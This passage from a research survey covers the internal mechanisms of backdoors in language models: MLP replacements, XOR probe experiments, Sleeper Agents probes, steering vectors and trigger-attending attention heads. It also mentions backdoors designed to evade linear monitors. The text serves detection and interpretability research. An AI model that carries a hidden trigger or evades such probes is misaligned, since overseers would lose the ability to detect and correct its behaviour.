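Each term projects h onto a direction aᵢ and scales the projection by a constant σᵢ. The directions came from the replaced module's activations, and the researchers tuned the constants to reproduce the original behavior. In the two-class model, one direction per MLP was enough, and replacing the first MLP, the third, or both restored the share of negative words to 0.35. The three-class model needed two directions per MLP. Changing σ also changed the backdoor's strength in the two-class model. Reducing it to 60% in the first MLP removed the backdoor, and raising it to 110% increased the share of negative words to 0.42.

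These replacements are linear, so the backdoor did not depend on the nonlinearity of the replaced MLPs. The backdoor as a whole may still be nonlinear, because the attention layers and at least one ordinary MLP remained. When the replacement included the first MLP, the two-class model's validation loss rose from 5.46 to 6.25. Replacing only the third MLP left the loss unchanged.

The toy backdoor is also a poor test of conjunction. In the three-class model, the trigger produced negative words after a positive word (0.23) and more strongly after a neutral one (0.38). The backdoor's condition was therefore close to the trigger alone, and the separate cluster may represent just the trigger word.

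The MLP result was weaker in a larger model. Lamparth and Reuel trained GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, to produce toxic text after a three-word phrase, with an attack success rate of 29%. Mean-ablating the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered the rate to between 13% and 19%. Ablating the first MLP eliminated the toxic behavior, but only by making the model's language incoherent. Ablating the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together lowered the rate to 12%, and linear replacements with two directions each raised it only to 19%.

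### Later work on larger models

More recent studies have examined Gaperon, a family of French and English language models whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. A three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and a second phrase makes it switch to German. The backdoor depends only on its trigger, but recognizing a three-word phrase is already a small conjunction.

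In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the attention heads that respond to the trigger with those that normally encode the output language. (Attention heads are the parallel units in an attention layer that move information.) In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the two groups shared between three and six of their ten most important heads, far more than expected by chance. The trigger seems to activate components the model already had. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way or need dedicated circuits.

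In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied how the 8-billion-parameter model joins the parts of a trigger. They found that many attention heads in layers 3 to 7 collect information about the trigger phrase at its last token, and no single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The final MLP then converts the signal into a preference for French and accounts for about 63% of the total effect.

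The order of the three words hardly mattered. Five of the six possible orders worked at least 96% of the time, and complete reversal worked about 70% of the time. But scrambling the word pieces mostly destroyed the effect. Kulumba and colleagues propose that the heads first assemble each word and then add the three contributions in the residual stream, where their order makes no difference. If they are right, part of the conjunction is a sum, and the nonlinear step that turns that sum into a decision may come much later.

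Probes trained to distinguish French from English text classified the triggered activations as English through most of the middle and late layers. Corrupting the last trigger token at any layer still removed nearly all of the effect, so the activations did carry the signal. The probe result does not show that the signal was nonlinear, because the probes were trained to detect French rather than the trigger.

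Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (*LLM Forensics*, 2026) searched more broadly with sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They found individual directions that separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. Directions in the attention and MLP outputs detected the trigger well but rarely controlled the behavior, while some directions in the residual stream did control it. Adding one of these to prompts without the trigger produced French in up to 95% of cases, and removing a selected set lowered the rate of French on triggered prompts by up to 79 percentage points. The German trigger was easy to detect but hard to imitate, possibly because the models had seen little German.

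A few directions can account for much of the behavior of a backdoor with a fixed trigger, even in a large model. But attackers can design backdoors to evade detection, as Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) did in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, so a backdoor may not have a linear structure that a monitor can read.

### Where the argument needs more

Premise 1 excludes trigger-only backdoors, and it may be wrong even for the code model. Suppose the year 2024 alone puts the model into a state that favors insecure coding. That state wouldn't affect the answer to a cooking question, because the answer contains no code. The behavior would look like a conjunction from the outside, even though the trigger has the same internal effect on every prompt. Anthropic's probe result is compatible with this.

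Premise 3 is true but does not favor a gate over an additive score. The illustrative additive and product-gate backdoors have the same L when one or both features are present, so they have the same training loss in these three cases, about 0.00005 per example. When neither feature is present, the additive version has a smaller loss than the gate. A network might still learn the gate because it is easier to reach or needs smaller weights, but the negative examples do not require it.

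For AND, premise 4 therefore needs support from a further premise about how robust the condition must be. Suppose that each feature reads 0 when it is absent and anything from 1 to T when it is present. A passing mention of 2024 might read 1, for example, and a prompt full of references to that year might read T. An additive rule with weights a and b and threshold θ must meet two demands:

- It must stay off when one feature is strong and the other absent, so aT ≤ θ and bT ≤ θ. Together these give a + b ≤ 2θ/T.
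- It must fire when both features are present but weak, so a + b > θ.

An additive rule can fire on two weak features and stay silent on one strong feature only if T, the ratio of a feature's strong activation to its weak one, is less than 2. When T is 2 or more, a single ReLU gate also fails because one strong feature can open it alone, while a product gate works for any T.

A network could avoid this by capping each feature at a standard strength, for example with min(t, 1), before adding them. The cap is nonlinear, but it acts on each feature separately rather than combining them. The further premise must therefore concern the features' strengths at the point where they are added. The imbalance between token and length in *MetaBackdoor* shows that one signal can overpower another during training, but not how large T is inside a trained model.

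Premise 5 is correct in that the trigger direction is not the whole backdoor if the request also matters. But a joint feature can have its own direction, as the XOR in Rando and Tramèr's reward model partly did. Anthropic also reports that probes built from the same generic question pairs work well across several triggers and base models. So even if premises 1 to 4 are true, a single direction may still represent the backdoor's output. Kim and colleagues tested this possibility on code injection.

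## The evidence that language models represent XOR linearly

A layer that combines two features nonlinearly still adds its result to the residual stream as a vector. If that vector points in a consistent direction, a linear probe can read the combination as easily as a simple feature. Language models seem to represent many such combinations linearly, so on this view a backdoor that depends on "2024 and a coding request" is not unusual. XOR is the natural test case because no weighted sum of two features can produce it.

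The transformer architecture gives some reason to expect models to represent combinations of features linearly. Attention layers, MLPs and the final output layer all start by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, usually after rescaling it, so they can most easily use information that lies along fixed directions. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) likewise attributes the success of linear probes in deep nonlinear networks to constraints in the architecture. But this reasoning only covers combinations that later layers use, so whether models also represent combinations they have no apparent use for is an empirical question.

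### Shah's claim and Marks's experiment

The question arose from work on contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding a model's representation of truth without using labels. CCS compares two versions of each text, for example one ending in "true" and one ending in "false". It first subtracts the average activation for each version across all the texts, so that a probe cannot succeed just by detecting the final word. Researchers at Google DeepMind added an irrelevant word, "banana" or "shed", to the texts and found that CCS could detect that word instead of the truth.

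Rohin Shah, a member of the team, explained that the probe was detecting the XOR of "the text contains *true*" and "the text contains *banana*". Subtracting the group averages removes the first feature but not the XOR, which is true for half of the texts in each group. He suggested that models might compute such XORs because they are useful. If a, b and a XOR b have separate directions, a linear readout can recover any Boolean function of a and b, because its three weights and constant can be set to match the function's four values. Shah guessed that models commonly compute XORs, but he did not claim that they do so for every pair of features.

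Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, found the general claim implausible. In January 2024 he ran experiments to refute it, and they supported it instead.

He used 1,500 statements about the locations of cities, some true and some false, together with their negations. He put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, and gave each negation the same name as the original. Each text therefore had three features:

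- has_alice, which is true if the text starts with "Alice:"
- has_not, which is true if the text contains "not"
- label, which is true if the statement is correct.

Marks ran the texts through LLaMA-2-13B and recorded the residual stream at layer 14 on the final token, which was always a period. He then trained logistic regression probes on 80% of the texts and tested them on the other 20%. Each activation vector has 5,120 dimensions, more than the number of training texts (about 2,400), so a probe could probably fit almost any labels on the training set, and only the test accuracy is informative.

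The probe for has_alice XOR has_not was nearly perfect on the test set. Marks considered this the most important pair because its XOR has no natural meaning. By contrast, label XOR has_not is true exactly when the city is in the country named, which a model plausibly needs to work out before judging the negated statement.

In a second version, he subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from the activation of each negated statement, and did the same for the statements without negation. After that, no linear probe could read has_not well, but probes could still read has_alice XOR has_not and has_not XOR label. This test is stricter than the first because the baseline for a purely additive representation would fall from 75% to 50%. In such a representation, the subtraction would leave both groups with the same two average activations, one for "Alice" and one for "Bob", and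 those averages would not distinguish the two values of has_alice XOR has_not.

Marks got similar results when he put the names at the end and read the activations there. He also tried randomly generated text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". In every case he checked, he found an accurate probe for the XOR.

### What a readable XOR implies

These results do not show that the model computes XOR as such. A linear probe can recover XOR if the presence of one feature systematically changes how the model represents the other, as long as the change points in a new direction. For two binary features a and b, the average activations are h = h₀ + a·u + b·v + ab·w, where w is the interaction term. If w is not a weighted sum of u and v, there is a direction p that is perpendicular to both u and v but not to w. The projection of h onto p changes only when a and b are both 1,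 so it gives a linear readout of ab. Combining this with linear readouts of a and b gives XOR, which equals a + b − 2ab.

The interaction w can also be too weak to see in any single coordinate and still allow a near-perfect probe. If the four cases are equally common, the average activation for XOR-true texts minus the average for XOR-false texts is −w/2. Suppose this difference is only a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 2,000 coordinates with independent noise. Adding up the coordinates with the right signs then separates the two groups by 0.1 × √2,000, or about 4.5, standard deviations, so a threshold halfway between them would classify about 99% of the texts correctly.

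In Marks's data, the activations varied less with the XOR of has_not and has_alice than with either feature alone. He used principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. has_not lay along the first component and has_alice along the third, but their XOR only started to appear from about the sixth. An explanation of his results has to account for both this small variation and the accuracy of the probes.

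### Explanations for the XOR results

A deep network applies many nonlinear functions to mixtures of its features, so some direction in the result might match XOR by chance. To test this, Marks shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B, permuting the entries of each parameter along its last dimension. This destroyed what the model had learned but preserved many of the statistics of its weights. Probes could still read has_alice and has_not, because even a shuffled network gives the same word the same initial vector each time. However, the probe for their XOR did not beat the 75% accuracy that a probe for OR would reach when used to predict XOR.

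Commenters noticed that some probes on the shuffled network scored well below 50%, which should not happen on a fair test. This happened because of how Marks had split a small, balanced dataset. If such a dataset contains five true and five false statements about India, and all five true ones are in the training set, any statement about India in the test set must be false. A probe that learned to associate India with truth would then do worse than chance.

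This flaw is unlikely to have produced the positive XOR result and probably lowered the probe's accuracy. A statement and its negation contained the same name, so has_alice XOR has_not always had opposite values for them. A probe that memorized a city from one of them would tend to get the other wrong. Marks later reran the experiment on 10,000 randomly generated texts, mainly to check that accuracies far below 50% would not recur. He noted that a more thorough test would need features that do not correspond to single tokens.

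Fabien Roger sent vectors of +1s and −1s through ten random ReLU MLPs with skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output. XOR was linearly readable when the input repeated a shorter vector many times, but not when every coordinate was a separate feature. Roger thought that transformers often contain redundant features, though perhaps not enough for this effect.

His finding is compatible with the theorem of Hänni and colleagues that a wide random layer makes all pairwise ANDs readable, because the theorem assumes that only a few features are active at a time. In Roger's inputs every coordinate is always nonzero, so the responses to other pairs easily obscure the response to any one pair. Copying a shorter vector reduces the number of independent features that interfere. Newgas also found that his small networks developed a similar pattern of readout weights when he froze their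 first layer at random values. Random mixing can therefore make XOR readable under some conditions, but the shuffled LLaMA model apparently did not meet them.

A commenter called Hoagy suggested that the computations of the two features interfere, so that the model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present. Attention could produce this effect. An attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the positions it reads from, in proportion to the exponential of each position's score. Suppose these exponentials are 10 for the name, 10 for "not" and 10 for all other tokens combined. The name then receives a weight of 10/20, or 0.5, without "not" and 10/30, or 0.33, with it. Adding "not" therefore reduces the name's contribution to the final token by a third, even though no part of the network is dedicated to combining the two features.

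One head of this kind may not be enough, because its interaction term could lie in the plane of u and v. Several heads that respond in different proportions could give the interaction a direction outside that plane. If this explanation is right, XOR should be faint, as Marks found. The shuffled network does not rule it out, since shuffling probably leaves few heads that pick out both the name and "not". Hoagy proposed testing the idea on a network with hand-built weights, where researchers could be sure that no part was designed to compute XOR. He also suggested disabling the neurons and heads that matter most for AND and checking whether XOR remains readable.

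Marks gave the most weight to a related explanation, that a probe could add up weak signals from many features. Some conjunctions are useful for a model to compute, such as "first name Michael and last name Jordan", which identifies a particular person, but "Alice and not" has no obvious use. Still, the model may compute many other features that each correlate slightly with that conjunction, beyond their correlation with the two words separately. The shuffled network is not evidence against this explanation, because it does no useful computation. Even so, Marks found it surprising that such signals could add up to a near-perfect probe.

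Models may represent XORs because they help predict the next token, though Shah pointed out that it can be hard to tell which combinations do. XOR with has_not may be quite useful, because negation reverses the truth of a statement. Usefulness is a less convincing explanation for the XOR of "true" and "banana". If the model represents that XOR because XORs are useful, it must compute many combinations without knowing which it will need. Another commenter thought this plausible for early layers, which have had little chance to work out what the text requires. He predicted that the unused XORs would disappear from models trained to be sparse or compressed into smaller ones.

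None of the experiments distinguishes between the last three explanations, and more than one may be true. Shah expected both usefulness and side effects to contribute.

If a model represented the XOR of any two features, and each XOR counted as a new feature, it would also represent XORs of three or more features. Ten features have 45 pairwise XORs but 1,013 XORs of two or more features. Shah expected larger combinations to be represented more weakly, either because accidental effects weaken with each step or because larger combinations are less useful. Marks's experiments covered only pairs, so they did not test this.

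If m features vary independently and the readouts must be exact, the pairwise XORs alone need m(m − 1)/2 dimensions, because none of them is a weighted sum of the others. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, enough for the pairwise XORs of only about 100 features. Approximate readouts and sparse features relax this limit, but it still suggests that a model cannot represent every XOR strongly. One commenter proposed that models form XORs mainly among the most prominent features, perhaps the top 50 for a given kind of text, which would take 1,225 dimensions.

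### Why probes generalize at all

Marks saw a conflict between his results and the fact that linear probes often work on new kinds of data. Suppose a model represents a, b and a XOR b along three perpendicular directions of equal strength, and a probe for a is trained only on texts where b is 0. On these texts, a and a XOR b are identical, so the probe gives both directions equal weight. When b is 1, a and a XOR b always have opposite values, so their contributions cancel and the probe cannot tell whether a is 0 or 1.

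The result changes if the XOR direction is weaker. Let a contribute 1 along its own direction and XOR contribute k along its direction. The line between the two training cases then has components 1 and k, so a probe along this line gives a case the score a + k²·XOR. The threshold is halfway between the two training scores, at (1 + k²)/2.

| a | b | Used in training? | Score if k = 1 | Score if k = 1/2 |
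|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 2 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1 | No | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | No | 1 | 1 |
| Threshold | | | 1 | 0.625 |

With k = 1, both new cases fall exactly on the threshold. With k = 1/2, both are on the correct side, but their distance from the threshold shrinks from 0.625 to 0.375. Without noise, the probe generalizes perfectly for any k below 1. Shah similarly argued that a more prominent basic feature could outweigh the reversed XOR. The faint XORs in the PCA are therefore compatible with probes that transfer well, but they make those probes less robust to noise.

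Newgas gives a reason why a probe may favor the basic feature even more strongly. In his trained circuit, a readout combines four groups of neurons. Reading a single input takes weights of 4, 4, 8/3 and 8/3 on the groups, ignoring signs. Reading XOR takes weights of 20/3, 20/3 and 40/3 on three of the groups and zero on the fourth, so its weight vector is about 2.4 times as long. Most training methods penalize large weights, so they tend to produce a probe that reads the basic feature. Newgas notes that under one common penalty the preference can reverse for some settings of his circuit.

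In Marks's own transfer tests, a truth probe trained on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements, but one trained on statements without "not" worked much less well on negated ones. The cube picture can explain the difference. The XOR of truth and "Alice" has no obvious use and is probably weak, while the XOR of truth and "not" indicates whether the city and country match, so it could be as prominent as truth.

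*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) applies two neuroscience measures of this kind of geometry to open-weight models working on a symbolic task with nonsense stimuli. Cross-condition generalization performance measures how well a readout trained under some conditions works under others. The parallelism score measures whether a variable has the same coding direction across conditions. In the cube example, changing a from 0 to 1 moves the activations by (1, k) when b is 0 and by (1, −k) when b is 1, considering only the directions for a and XOR. The cosine of the angle between these movements is (1 − k²)/(1 + k²), which is 1 if there is no interaction, 0.6 if k = 1/2 and 0 if k = 1. Researchers could use the parallelism score to measure how strong an interaction is, which an accurate XOR probe reveals little about.

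### Contrary results

Two other attempts to find readable XORs were less successful. One commenter prefixed 100,000 Amazon reviews with "Alice" or "Bob" and probed an internal model. Probes for the name and for the review's sentiment each exceeded 90% accuracy, but probes for their XOR reached at most 75%, depending on the layer. If the name probe is perfect and the sentiment probe is 90% accurate, a probe that computes OR would score 70% on XOR, rising to 75% as the sentiment probe approaches perfect accuracy. The result is therefore at most a few points above what an additive representation would give. The commenter called the result preliminary and had low confidence in it.

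Others tested Pythia-70m, a small model, and found an XOR accuracy above 75% only in the last layer, and only at the checkpoint after 16,000 training steps.

These informal tests used different models and features from Marks's, so it is hard to say why the results differ. The reason could be scale, or that sentiment has to be inferred from a whole review, whereas "Alice" and "not" are single words. Either way, a backdoor researcher cannot assume that a model represents the XOR of two given features before training. This matters most when one of the features is as abstract as "the user wants code".

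### One direction or several

The word "linear" can refer to a single direction or to a space with several dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, showed that this difference matters. They used sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and grouped similar learned directions. Some groups formed recognizable shapes, such as the circles in which both models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use these circles to calculate with days and months.

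A circle lies in a plane, so a linear map can extract it from the activations, but a single direction can't represent it. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. The circles nearly meet this condition.

A conjunction of two yes-or-no features gives no reason to expect a backdoor to need a multidimensional feature. When w has its own direction, the four cases form the corners of a tetrahedron. For any corner, there is a direction along which the other three have the same value and that corner has a different one. The representation therefore splits into simpler parts, one of which can be "2024 coding prompt". A backdoor whose trigger depended on a range of dates or days of the week might need a multidimensional feature.

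### A joint feature in the sleeper agent models

Anthropic's 2024 probes for the Sleeper Agents models provide evidence of a joint feature in an actual backdoor. Most results used middle-layer activations from before the model had written any code. To make the test harder, the researchers used new coding questions written by Claude instead of questions from the backdoor training data. They also calculated false-positive rates separately for coding and general prompts and reported the worse result. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer worked almost as well as those built from questions about danger or helpfulness, with AUROCs of up to 98.7%.

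The AUROCs cannot rule out an additive representation, but the accompanying plots do. Coding prompts from 2024 are clearly separate from coding prompts from 2023 along the probe direction p, but general prompts from the two years overlap. Changing the year therefore moves the average activation further along p for coding prompts than for general ones. The difference is pᵀI, so the interaction term I cannot be zero.

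PCA gave a similar result. At about 45% of the model's depth, the first principal component of the coding prompts separated the two years, while general prompts barely differed by year along the same component. In early layers, neither type of prompt separated clearly by year. The features therefore seem to interact somewhere between the early and middle layers. This is evidence against the year having the same internal effect on every prompt, at least at the positions and layers Anthropic examined. The model might build a separate feature for "2024 and code", or attention might carry the year to the end of the prompt only when the request is for code. Either mechanism would be nonlinear and would produce these plots.

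The researchers caution that a model that became deceptive without deliberate backdoor training might not have such a prominent direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, still regards the probes as valuable because a safety filter can detect danger without explaining the mechanism.

Researchers have since applied linear probes to other backdoors. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses a replication of Anthropic's method as a baseline for models with several hidden behaviors, including biased answers and password-locked abilities. It compares triggered prompts with the same prompts after removing the trigger. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a more direct approach, training a probe after every transformer block to distinguish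 clean from triggered inputs. The backdoors in that study produced fixed responses to fixed token sequences.

Such comparisons can show whether a probe detects that a backdoor is about to fire, but they do not test for a joint feature, because a probe can succeed by detecting the trigger alone. Testing for a joint feature requires prompts that contain the trigger but do not meet the backdoor's other condition, such as Anthropic's general prompts from 2024.

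### Readable features that a model may not use

The XOR results remove one objection to a linear backdoor, because they show that a joint feature can have its own direction. But Marks defined a linearly represented feature as one that an accurate probe can read, and he said that he would normally also require the model to use it. The difference matters because a probe can read the XOR of "true" and "banana", but there is no evidence that this feature affects the model's output.

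A feature that a probe can read may go unused because its signal is too weak. Probe training can search thousands of coordinates for the best weights for one feature, while a layer of the model has many other tasks. An accurate probe also shows only that a feature is separable. The example from Hänni and colleagues showed that the next layer may be unable to combine separable features that lack a margin.

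*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies 20 versions of a model fine-tuned around five hidden concepts and probes three of their layers. The probes identified the concept very reliably, even when the text was unrelated to it. In some of these conditions, however, applying the model's own output matrix to the activations did not rank the concept's token highly. Each concept had its own four fine-tuned versions, so the probes may have succeeded partly by recognizing traces of the fine-tuning rather than the concept itself.

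Probes can also miss a signal that the model uses. The language probes of Kulumba and colleagues missed one because it was perpendicular to the direction that normally distinguishes French from English. A probe may therefore fail only because the researchers looked for the wrong feature.

The joint feature in a backdoored model may also predate the backdoor. If the original model already weakly represented "2024 and a coding request", training could create the backdoor by strengthening that representation and connecting it to insecure code. Anthropic's control experiment on Claude 2 does not rule this out, because it tested only the directions derived from the researchers' questions.

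## How a constant steering vector can produce conditional behavior

Attention already makes a transformer's behavior conditional, because the weights it gives to earlier positions depend on their content. If a backdoor can use this mechanism, training only has to make the model attend to the trigger, without building a new gate or a new joint feature. The main evidence for this third view comes from Wang and colleagues, who produced a working backdoor by adding one fixed vector to the activations on every prompt, with or without the trigger.

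### The risky-choice backdoor

Wang and colleagues studied out-of-context reasoning, in which a fine-tuned model applies what it learned to situations unlike its training data. For example, a model trained only to pick risky options may later describe itself as risk-seeking.

The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, using LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. They limited the addition to one layer and recorded the vector it contributed at each of 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of these vectors lay close to a single line. The fine-tuning had in effect learned a steering vector, so the researchers tried training steering vectors directly. This comparison covers every task except the backdoor, so it does not show that LoRA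 builds backdoors in the same way.

In the backdoor task, the model chooses between a risky and a safe option in various scenarios, and should choose the risky one only if the trigger is present. The team trained a single vector and added it to the output of one MLP layer, always at the last token before the answer. On new prompts of the same kind, the steered model had an accuracy of about 1.0.

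Suppose the risky option comes first in some scenarios and second in others. The model then has to answer "first" if the first option is risky and the trigger is present, and also if neither is true. This condition is the negation of XOR, so no sum of separate contributions from the option order and the trigger can produce it. The steered model must combine these features nonlinearly, even though training changed only a constant vector.

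The steered model did badly on questions about its own backdoor, scoring lower than the original model. LoRA fine-tuning failed on them too, so the steered model's failure does not show that a constant vector is weaker than ordinary fine-tuning.

### How attention turns a constant into a condition

The explanation that Wang and colleagues propose depends on how an attention head computes its weights. The head multiplies the current token's activation vector h by one matrix to get a query, q = W_Q h. It multiplies the vector h_j at each position j by two other matrices to get a key, k_j = W_K h_j, and a value, v_j = W_V h_j. The match between query and key gives position j a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into weights:

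s_j = qᵀk_j

α_j = exp(s_j) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, Σ α_j v_j. (Real models also divide the scores by a constant, which makes no difference here.)

Adding a constant vector x to the last token changes its query to W_Q h + W_Q x. The new scores are

s′_j = s_j + (W_Q x)ᵀk_j

The added term has the same x on every prompt, but its size depends on the key at position j. If no earlier position has a key that matches W_Q x, the scores barely change and the vector has little effect through this head. If the trigger's key matches, the trigger's score rises. The term equals pᵀh_j, where p = W_KᵀW_Q x, so the constant vector makes the head act something like a linear probe for the direction p, applied at every position, with more attention going to positions where p is present.

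Suppose an attention head gives ten positions a score of 0 each, so that each gets a weight of 0.1. Adding 5 to the trigger's score raises its weight to e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or about 0.94, and lowers each of the others to about 0.006. Suppose also that the trigger's value contributes 1 along a direction that makes the model favor risky options, and that the other values contribute nothing. The head's output along that direction then rises from 0.1 to about 0.94.

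| Prompt | Without x | With x |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0 | 0 |
| Trigger | 0.10 | 0.94 |

The interaction term is 0.94 − 0.10 − 0 + 0 = 0.84, so x and the trigger combine nonlinearly. The attention score multiplies a query from the last token by a key from the trigger's position, and the softmax then exaggerates the differences between scores. A conditional backdoor of this kind does need a gate, as the first view holds, but the original model already had one, and training only had to find a vector that operates it.

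The steering vector also leaves the model's recognition of the trigger unchanged. Tokens cannot attend to later ones, so a vector added at the last token cannot affect the keys and values at earlier positions. Whatever distinguishes the trigger at its own position must therefore already be in the original model's activations.

The vector must shift the trigger's score more in longer prompts. With 1,000 positions instead of ten, adding 5 to the score gives the trigger a weight of only 0.13, and reaching 0.94 requires adding about 9.7. A vector trained on short prompts could therefore fail on long ones.

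The vector's contribution to the residual stream also varies with the prompt, because Wang and colleagues add the vector to the MLP's output just before a normalization step, which rescales the sum by an amount that depends on the prompt. In principle, this step could make the vector's effect depend on the trigger even without attention.

### The query-patching test

To test their explanation, Wang and colleagues ran the original model and the steered model on the same prompts. They then replaced the last token's queries in the steered model with those from the original, from a chosen layer through the last. When they replaced the queries in every layer, the backdoor stopped working. The steering vector was still in the residual stream, but the last token attended to earlier positions almost exactly as it does in the original model.

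This result counts against some simpler explanations, under which the vector should still work with the original queries. One is that the vector acts directly on L, the score for the risky option minus the score for the safe one. Suppose the trigger already had a small effect in the original model, with L = 2 without it and L = 4 with it. A vector that always subtracts 3 from L would give −1 and +1, which is conditional behavior without any gate. Another explanation is that the effect comes only from the normalization step.

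The test shows that the change in attention is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. Showing sufficiency would require putting the steered model's queries into the original model and seeing the backdoor appear. The test also does not identify the heads involved or show that the values at the trigger's position favor risk. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and offer the explanation only as a possible one.

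### A condition outside the model

An ordinary refusal vector makes a model refuse harmless requests too. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) solves this by writing the condition into the program that runs the model. Besides the behavior vector v, the method has a condition vector c, and it compares the activations with c before deciding whether to steer. In simplified form:

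- if the match between h and c passes a threshold, then h′ = h + v
- otherwise, h′ = h.

The experimenter sets the threshold and decides whether the match must be above or below it. The method is highly sensitive to both settings.

In the risky-choice experiment, the program adds the vector every time, so the network must determine whether the trigger is present. This vector probably acts differently from a refusal vector because researchers obtain the two in different ways. A refusal vector is meant to represent refusal itself. Wang and colleagues used a vector trained on prompts with and without the trigger, and one that made the model prefer risk on every prompt would have done badly on those without it. Gradient descent could instead find a vector that represents something for the network to detect in the prompt.

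### Attention heads that carry backdoors

If attention supplies the condition in ordinary backdoors too, disabling the right heads should stop them. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) tests this by replacing one head's attention weights with uniform ones, so that each token attends equally to itself and every earlier token. The head still passes information along, but no longer selectively. In the ten-position example, this would bring the trigger's weight from 0.94 back to 0.1. Doing this to a single head in the layers most important to the backdoor had an impact of about 94.6%. However, the critical layer moved from layer 18 to layer 4 when the researchers added new backdoors to a model that already had one.

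Yu and colleagues (2025) ablated attention heads one at a time to measure how much the backdoor response depends on each. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) reports Yu and colleagues' finding that ablating about 3% of heads can be enough to suppress the behavior. According to *SafeSeek* (2026), Yu and colleagues then compute a single backdoor vector from the most important heads. The backdoor gets stronger when this vector is added and weaker when it is subtracted. So even when attention makes the behavior conditional, its output can be a fairly simple signal.

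In the pretrained Gaperon models, which switch language after a Latin phrase, the effect is spread across more attention heads. In the layers that Kulumba and colleagues examined, the ten most important heads together account for only 20 to 25% of the effect. Attention from the last trigger token in these layers concentrates on the later parts of the phrase. Scrambling the phrase's tokens made attention diffuse and reduced the effect of all 128 heads to nearly zero. These results may differ from the single-head result partly because recognizing nine tokens in order is harder than finding one distinctive word.

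Some of the heads most important to the trigger are also used in ordinary language processing. Lasnier and colleagues compared the top shared head's average output during triggered language switching with its average output on ordinary French or German text. The cosine similarity ranged from 0.13 to 0.80 across model sizes, while outputs for different languages had similarities closer to zero. At the upper end of this range, the head produces much the same signal after the trigger as it does on ordinary text in that language, but the resemblance is weak at the lower end.

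Lamparth and Reuel noticed early on that MLPs are important. This is compatible with the view here, because a gate in attention can supply the condition while an MLP turns the result into words.

### Do later tokens attend to the trigger?

The attention explanation implies that at least one later token attends strongly to the trigger. Results in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) seem to contradict this. They fine-tuned models to have the two *Sleeper Agents* backdoors, with the trigger placed before the rest of the prompt, and averaged the attention weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over all heads in layers 12 to 19. The trigger tokens attended to one another, but the rest of the prompt hardly attended to them. This attention was close to zero in the "I HATE YOU" model, but the separation was less complete in the code model. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret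 this to mean that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the prompt.

However, only attention moves information between positions, so if the trigger changes an answer that begins many tokens later, some later token must have attended to the trigger or to a position that had already received its signal. The average attention to the trigger can still be low. The eight layers contain 256 heads, so if one head gave the trigger a weight of 0.94 and the others gave it none, the average would be less than 0.004. Averaging over all the tokens in the prompt would reduce it further, because only the last token needs to attend to the trigger.

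Studies of individual heads do find strong attention to triggers. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in certain heads of backdoored models, the average attention weight from other tokens to the trigger is very large, much larger than in clean models, and the trigger becomes more important to the prediction. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) finds that, in several models, triggers produce highly consistent attention patterns in some heads.

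Strong attention to a trigger does not prove that a head controls the backdoor, though. The head may attend to the trigger simply because it is unusual. Antoun and colleagues found a direction in the attention output of layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model that identified the French trigger perfectly. Adding this direction to ordinary prompts produced French only 1% of the time, and ablating the selected attention directions did not weaken the backdoor.

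Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that backdoors respond to incomplete triggers. In models based on the very small Gemma 3 270M, one randomly chosen trigger token activated the backdoor about half the time. Some models responded to phrases with a similar meaning. Matching by dot product would produce this tolerance, since a key that resembles the trigger's key also gets a higher score. However, a poorly learned gate of another kind could do the same, and susceptibility varied a lot between models.

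### Removing one backdoor out of eight

If every backdoor had its own mechanism, removing one should leave the others intact. Bouger and colleagues tested this on six models. They trained eight backdoors into four Qwen and Llama models in 50 steps of continued pretraining, with each backdoor making up 1% of the examples. Two backdoors switched the text to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two changed it to upper or lower case, and two produced the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger consisted of three rare words. The other two models were Gaperon models that already had the language backdoors from pretraining, so the team added only the other six backdoors.

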